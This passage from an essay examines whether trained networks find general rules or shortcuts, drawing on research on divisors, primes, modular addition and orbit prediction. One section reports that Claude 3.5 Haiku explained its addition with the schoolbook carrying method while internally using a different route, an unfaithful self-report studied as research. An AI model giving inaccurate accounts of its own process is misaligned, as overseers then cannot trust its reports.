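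Suppose somebody trains a network to predict every domino in the nine-loop machine for inputs up to 840, and claims that it works by representing primality. Probing for primality would probably succeed, but this would prove little, because the network has to predict whether the prime stretch falls, which up to 840 is the same as predicting whether the number is prime. One could therefore read primality straight from the output.

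An intervention would be more informative. The researcher could run the network on 637 and change the part of its activity that seems to represent whether the number is prime, without changing anything it represents about the loops. If the network then predicts that the divisor stretch will stand, it uses its representation of primality. If its prediction stays the same, it probably works from the loops and gates, which would be evidence against the claim.

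The researcher could also try 841, which is outside the training range and is the first composite number that the machine misses. A network that relies on primality should predict that the divisor stretch falls, while one that follows the signals should correctly predict that it stands. So representing primality isn't the same as understanding this machine either. Someone who understands it expects the stretch to stand and knows that the machine has failed to detect that 841 is composite.

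A further test comes from a review that an AI system wrote for AAAI and that the senior committee member refused to use. The test would present a system with several machines that depend on the same abstract property but are built from different things, such as dominoes, circuits or cellular automata. The system would have to identify the property and carry its explanation from one machine to the next. A system that knew only about standing and fallen dominoes would have to start again with the circuits.

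These tests all check for world models that contain more than Gupta and Pruthi allowed. Their domino example supports the claim that state tracking is not enough, if the states are domino positions. The claim that world models are not enough is much broader. It would have to cover a model that represented the dominoes, the numbers and how the layout connects them, and Gupta and Pruthi set such models aside without examining one.

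Poincaré's case may be better evidence for the broader claim. Whether the input row holds a prime number of dominoes is a fact about the machine, so a model of the machine could naturally include it. But a line in a proof is the key step because of what the mathematician is trying to do, and a model that tracked only the lines and the rules of logic would leave that out. The model could also include the mathematician's aims, since mathematicians are part of the world too, but nobody has found anything like that by probing for discs on a board.

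## Do trained networks find the rule behind their data?

Some trained networks find the rule behind their data, but many find shortcuts that give the same answers most of the time. Accuracy alone often doesn't show which a network has found, just as the run with 641 didn't distinguish the five domino machines. To find out, researchers have looked inside networks and tested them on problems unlike the ones they trained on. Much of this work uses arithmetic, because people already know the rules and can calculate which problems each shortcut would get wrong.

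### Divisors and last digits

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 637 and 84, the remainders are 49, 35, 14, 7 and 0, so the answer is 7, the last remainder before 0.

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on pairs of numbers up to a million. The network given ordinary decimal digits got 84.7% of new random pairs right, but it hadn't learned Euclid's method. Of the answers from 1 to 100, it could give only 13 correctly: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. These are all products of 2s and 5s, so one can check whether they divide a number by looking at its last few digits. When the correct answer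 wasn't on this list, the network almost always gave the largest number on the list that divided both. By that rule, its answer for 637 and 84 would be 1.

The accuracy was high because about 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1. Charton also wrote the numbers in other bases, and the accuracy varied widely even though a number's divisors are the same in every base. In base 31, accuracy was 61.3%, about what one would get by always answering 1. In base 30, where the last digits reveal multiples of 2, 3 and 5, it was 94.7%. A network with fewer than 300,000 adjustable weights scored 93.3% in base 30, almost the same as the 93.4% scored by one with 714 million.

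Longer training sometimes added divisors to the list. One network, working in base 1000, made no visible progress for about 100 rounds of training. Then, within five rounds, its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor was 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. Charton's best network, trained on examples with more small numbers and more large common divisors, gave the right answer for 91 of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100. It still worked from a list of divisors, so it was more like the nine-loop machine with extra loops than like Euclid's method.

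### A function with no useful halfway point

The Möbius function is harder to learn. It is 0 if some prime divides a number more than once. Otherwise it is 1 for an even number of prime factors and −1 for an odd number. So it is −1 for 641 (a prime), 1 for 341 (11 × 31) and 0 for 637 (7 × 7 × 13).

In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained transformers to predict this function for numbers up to ten trillion. He gave them each number's remainders when divided by the first hundred primes, which is equivalent to giving them the signal's position in each of a hundred domino loops, the largest with 541 dominoes. The networks got 50.98% of new numbers right, compared with 39.2% for always guessing 0. When they had to predict only whether any prime factor was repeated, they got 70.64% right, compared with 60.79% for always guessing "no".

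Lowry-Duda at first suspected that the networks were reconstructing the numbers from their remainders. The networks failed several tests of this, so he tried giving them less information. With only the remainders for 2 and 3, a network still scored 70.1% on the simpler task, because numbers with a repeated prime factor are often multiples of 4, and therefore even. About 59% of even numbers have a repeated prime factor, compared with only 19% of odd numbers. Guessing "repeated" for every even number and "not repeated" for every odd one is therefore right about 70.3% of the time. This rule gives the right answer for 641, which is prime, but the wrong one for 637, which is 7 × 7 × 13.

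All of the networks' success on the full Möbius function came from this kind of clue. They couldn't distinguish 1 from −1 at all. Lowry-Duda thought that he and other mathematicians had misled themselves by looking for ways to *compute* the function from remainders, when training only rewards a network for *predicting* it.

He also recalled a remark by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg about networks that receive the number itself. Such a network can learn to check for multiples of 4, 9, 25 and so on, which is enough to detect repeated factors about 96.7% of the time. Ellenberg expected further training to produce nearly perfect accuracy with almost no understanding. This is a little harsh, since the definition requires exactly that check for squares of primes. A network that checked all of them would have found the rule, although that would not explain why checking so few squares works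 for so many numbers.

The difference between 1 and −1 is hard to learn because knowing part of the rule barely improves a network's answers. A network that learns one more common divisor immediately gets more answers right, but a network that finds all but one of a number's prime factors still gets the sign wrong.

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, turned a similar idea into a proof. The proof covers networks of any size in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, trained by a noisy version of the usual step-by-step method. The networks receive either a number's remainders on division by many primes or its digits in a prime base. As the inputs get longer, the chance that a network does noticeably better than always answering 0 approaches zero, unless the number of training steps or their precision grows extremely fast. The proof doesn't cover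 transformers like Lowry-Duda's, though Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too.

### Learning primes from examples

Attempts to teach networks the primes have mostly failed. *Deep-Learning the Landscape* (2017) describes a network that had to give the nth prime for each n from 1 to 5,000 and got five right. The paper included this example as one that was sure to fail.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of how well a system recognizes primes. Only about 7% of numbers near a million are prime, so a system that always answers "not prime" is right about 93% of the time. A better measure is the share of primes that the system finds. Kolpakov and Rocke (2024), in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*, report that an earlier network found about one prime in a thousand. They instead applied a method based on decision trees to the binary digits of numbers up to about 16.8 million. *Neural Prime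 Sieves* (Kakkar, 2026) reports that this method found 2.2% of the primes.

The form of the input matters here too. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms*, found that automated systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft couldn't even sort numbers by their remainders after division by small primes without specially prepared inputs. A simple method succeeded when given waves that repeat at regular intervals, as multiples do. *Machine Learnability as a Measure of Order in Aperiodic Sequences* (2025) reports that an image network, given pictures of the whole numbers arranged in a spiral with primes as white pixels, predicted primes better than it could have from their frequency alone. However, the patterns it used faded at higher numbers faster than the primes themselves thinned out.

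Kolpakov and Rocke argued that such failures are inevitable because the sequence of primes is, in effect, random. A truly random sequence has no description much shorter than itself. But they admitted that a computer program can list the primes. Such a program can be only a few lines long, however many primes it lists, so the primes have a short rule even though they may look random to a learning system.

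Kakkar trained a network on a more modest task, deciding whether a number already known to be prime belonged to special families such as the twin primes, which have another prime two away. The network received the number, its remainders when divided by small primes, and the gap back to the previous prime. For 641, the previous prime is 631, so the network would have to determine whether 643 is prime. The remainders would settle this, because they show that no prime up to 37 divides 643. Near $10^{16}$, the same remainders rule out only a few small divisors.

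The network was trained on primes up to a billion. As Kakkar tested it on larger and larger primes, up to $10^{16}$, the share of non-twins it classified correctly rose from 81% to 98%, while the share of twins it classified correctly fell from 94% to 53%. Kakkar took the rise as a sign that the network had learned something real about how primes thin out. It probably had. It seems to have learned that twins are rarer among large primes and to have classified more of them as non-twins. That pattern is real, but it doesn't identify which primes are twins.

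These results are weak evidence of what a current language model can do with primes. The small networks had to find the rule from examples alone, whereas a language model's training data includes the definition of a prime many times, and the model can write out the divisions or run a program.

### A proof about the shortest network

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, proved that a certain kind of network learns to recognize primes from examples. Suppose we pick $n$ random numbers between 1 and $N$ and label each one "prime" or "not prime". Of the many networks that fit all the labels, we choose the one whose weights take the fewest bits to write down. The theorem implies that this network's chance of being wrong about a new random number in the same range is at most a constant times $\ln N / n$, where $\ln N$ is the natural logarithm of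 $N$. With enough examples, this bound is much smaller than the share of numbers that are prime, so the network can't be succeeding just by always answering "not prime".

The proof starts from a short program that tests whether a number is prime by multiplying pairs of smaller numbers and checking whether any product equals it. Chatterjee and Sudijono showed how to turn such a program into a network that also has a short description. The shortest network that fits the labels has a description no longer than that network's, and few networks have descriptions that short. With enough examples, an inaccurate network is very unlikely to fit them all by luck.

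For example, suppose a network can be described in 1,000 bits or less. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ such networks, and each one that is wrong more than 1% of the time has less than a $0.99^{70{,}000}$ chance of fitting 70,000 random examples. Multiplying these two numbers shows that the chance of any such inaccurate network fitting all the examples is less than about 1 in 16,000. So a network this short that fits them all is almost certainly at least 99% accurate.

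The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would find this network. Training makes small changes that reduce the errors and stops at whatever network results. It doesn't compare the descriptions of all the networks that fit, and there would be far too many to compare. For example, a short program can compute the Möbius function, so the same reasoning should apply to the shortest network that fits its values. But Pozdnyakov proved that a common kind of training almost always fails to learn this function.

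Even the shortest network might not contain the exact rule, because the theorem only limits how often the network is wrong on average. A machine that fails only at 841 and a few other numbers is wrong so rarely that it could stay within this limit. The theorem also applies only to numbers from the same range as the examples, so a network that is right up to $N$ could be useless beyond it.

### Adding by turning circles

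Ordinary training did find a general rule in a simpler case, modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and a different group of colleagues trained a small transformer to do this kind of addition with 113 numbers instead of 12, so the right answer for 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13.

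Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz describe the experiment in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on new ones, as if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". By switching off different parts of the network at different stages, Nanda's group found that a general method had been forming gradually while the network still relied on memorization, and that the jump came when training removed the memorized answers.

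The general method uses angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 when the answer matches the sum and smaller otherwise. But on a circle of 113 numbers, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so for 55 + 71 the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. The network solves this problem by using several circles at once, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. In the table's example with two circles, each number is one step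 further round than the last on the slow circle and 40 steps further on the fast one.

| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score on slow circle | Score on fast circle | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 1.58 |

On the slow circle, 13 and 14 score almost the same, and on the fast one, 13 and 30 do, but only 13 scores well on both. The trained network used circles at five speeds.

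A loop of 113 dominoes could do the same sum more simply. A signal that travels 55 dominoes and then another 71 ends up 13 past its starting point. Training gave the network a substitute for this loop, built from sines and cosines.

This is good evidence that training can find a rule. Memorizing the examples would not have helped with new sums, and the researchers could say exactly how the network got them right. But the rule only covers this circle, and the network has no way to add on a circle of 114.

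The training method also discouraged memorizing through weight decay, a penalty on large weights. David Freeborn ran a similar experiment for *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. He notes that without this penalty the network may go on memorizing indefinitely. Weight decay roughly favors simplicity, so it makes ordinary training a little more like Chatterjee and Sudijono's search for the shortest network.

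### How Claude added 36 and 59

Large language models also learn to add, though they don't seem to use a single method. Freeborn cites work from 2025 by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that the models they studied used a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each work for some numbers, rather than memorized sums or a general procedure. One rule might determine whether the sum is even, another its last digit, and another its approximate size, and the model combines them to produce the answer.

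Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one route through the network estimated the sum at around 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. The estimate only has to be accurate to within about five, because the other route supplies the last digit.

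The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but the network had used a different method.

The same thing could happen with the domino machines. Suppose the builder with the printed list of primes put a card on his machine that read, "I tried every possible divisor of 641 and none worked." The arithmetic would be right, but the machine wouldn't have tried any divisors. Anyone who believed the card would expect the machine to classify 1,001 correctly, but it fails because its list stops at 1,000. In Marr's terms, the card describes an algorithm that could compute the function, but not the one the machine uses.

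"How did you get 95?" can also be two different questions. A teacher may want the pupil to show that 95 is right, which carrying the 1 does well. A psychologist may want to know what went on in the pupil's head. Many adults would add 59 to 36 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, but would still explain carrying to a child who asked. Claude's reply answers the teacher's question well but is false as an answer to the psychologist's, and it showed no sign that the model had distinguished between the two.

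The Anthropic researchers offered a plausible explanation, which is that the model learned how to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying, but learned to do addition separately, because training rewarded it for predicting the next word correctly by any method that worked. Training didn't require the model's explanation to match its method.

The example shows that a correct explanation of an answer is poor evidence of how a system found it, even when the explanation comes from the system itself. This doesn't mean that everything a language model writes about its methods is false. If a model writes "6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1" before it gives an answer, those words become part of its input and may well affect the result. In this case, the model gave its explanation after it had already produced 95.

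### Orbits without gravity

Physics has another example of the difference between predicting well and finding the rule behind the data. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, or slightly squashed circles. Isaac Newton later derived such orbits from a law of gravity in which the force between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The two accounts work about equally well for predicting where Mars will be next month, but Newton's also applies to cannonballs and tides.

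Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues at Harvard and MIT used this comparison to test networks. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), they wanted a way to check whether a system that predicts something also understands it. They first trained a network to continue sequences, such as the positions of planets over time. They then trained it a bit more on a small amount of data from a new task that depends on the same underlying facts, and looked at how it handled cases the new data didn't cover. A network that had learned the real structure should use it in those cases.

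The network that had learned to predict orbits consistently failed to apply Newton's mechanics when the researchers adapted it to new problems in physics. For example, when they had it predict the forces acting on planets, the formula that best matched its answers differed from Newton's and changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned different shortcuts for different tasks.

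Simpler worlds gave better results. In one, a frog jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". A listener who can't see the pond can use the calls to work out where the frog is, because the frog can't jump past the end of the row. With two or three pads, the networks' guesses on new tasks fitted the frog's real position well, but they got worse as the researchers added pads. Networks trained on Othello were much better at predicting legal moves than at inferring the whole board. The earlier evidence that such a network tracks the board still stands, because a network can use information for one task and fail to use it for another.

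Vafa said in the summer of 2025 that the team was asking whether AI systems had yet got from predictions to a model of the world, not whether they ever could. The answer applies to the networks they tested. The test is also demanding, since Kepler never found Newton's law. But it can be useful even if no network finds such a law. Predicting orbits is like the run with 641, which several different machines get right, and a new task can tell networks apart in the way that an input on which those machines disagree would.

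Freeborn's experiment with Mars shows how much depends on what the designer builds in. He used observations by Tycho Brahe, whose records Kepler had worked from. One network learned to draw smooth curves through the planet's recorded positions in the sky. It picked up real patterns, including the times when Mars seems to move backwards, but contained nothing about the shape of the orbit. Freeborn built the other system so that it could only describe ellipses around the Sun. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far an ellipse is from a circle, as 0.096 (the modern value is about 0.093). It put the Martian year at 687.05 days, which is nearly exact. These results are impressive, but the system only had to find which ellipse Mars follows, whereas Kepler had to discover that the orbit was an ellipse.

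### Is finding the rule the same as understanding it?

Beckmann and Queloz think results like these are signs of understanding, which they describe as seeing connections. They distinguish three forms. *Conceptual* understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. A Claude model, for example, had a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers strengthened this pattern, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects facts and keeps them up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board. *Principled* understanding replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that produces them, and modular addition is their main example.

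They don't think this makes networks similar to people. They consider the parallel routes in Claude's addition typical of language models, which they call "strange minds". They would rather study how these minds work than argue over whether the word "understanding" applies.

The domino computer raises a problem for Beckmann and Queloz's third form, principled understanding. The machine with a loop for every possible divisor follows a general procedure instead of storing a list of primes, so it works for numbers nobody has tried. That is most of what they require for principled understanding, but the machine doesn't understand primes. They could answer that the network discovered its rule, whereas a builder designed the dominoes. This difference in origin is important, but someone could copy the network's weights by hand into a new network that had never seen an example. The copy would add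 exactly as well as the original, so it would be strange if only one of them understood addition. A better answer is that principled understanding is supposed to build on the other two forms, and the dominoes have no concepts to build on. However, the small network for modular addition doesn't have much to build on either.

Freeborn avoids the problem by using a less demanding definition of understanding. On his definition, a system understands some property of a thing if it contains an adequate model of the thing, the model tracks the property without just memorizing it, stable links connect the model to the thing, and the system can use the model to make predictions. He calls this notion deliberately thin, and says that it comes in degrees and isn't meant to capture the everyday meaning of "understanding".

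By this definition, the nine-loop machine has some understanding of which numbers up to 840 are prime. Its loops track divisibility, the length of the input row links them to a number, and the two stretches give the prediction. The machine with the printed list has none, because a list has to grow with the number of cases it covers. The definition marks a real difference between the two machines, and Freeborn can consistently accept both results, though many people will take the first as proof that the definition is too generous. He and a critic who says that dominoes understand nothing may mean different things by "understand".

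His more interesting claim is that networks' understanding is usually "fractured". A fractured system has many pieces of knowledge that each work in some cases but don't support one another. The printed list is an extreme example, since we could learn nothing about the entry for 643 from a misprint at 641. In modular addition, the answers depended on one another much more after the network found the general method, because the same few circles produced them all.

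Freeborn gives three reasons why fractured solutions should be common. A large network can represent a huge number of them. Training finds them easily because it works by small improvements, and learning a local rule reduces errors immediately. Once the errors are low enough, there is little pressure on the network to reorganize what it has learned. A unified solution tends to appear only when something such as weight decay adds that pressure and there is a simple rule that the network can represent.

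Much of the evidence fits the idea that trained networks have fractured knowledge. Charton's networks extended their lists by one power of a prime at a time, such as 8 or 25, Lowry-Duda's relied on whether a number was even, and Claude combined a rough estimate of a sum with its last digit. But people's knowledge can be fractured too. Freeborn points out that people catch balls without using Newton's laws, and he counts this as real understanding. A person could also sensibly check a sum by estimating it and working out the last digit.

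It is harder to establish whether fracture is the *usual* result, because researchers choose tasks they can analyse, and nobody knows how typical those tasks are of everything a large model learns. Freeborn's own four experiments and case studies covered modular addition, Othello, the orbit of Mars, and the shape of a ring, which a network learned from the values at separate points. He concluded that the networks had gained some real understanding in all four, so most of his evidence for fracture comes from other people's work.
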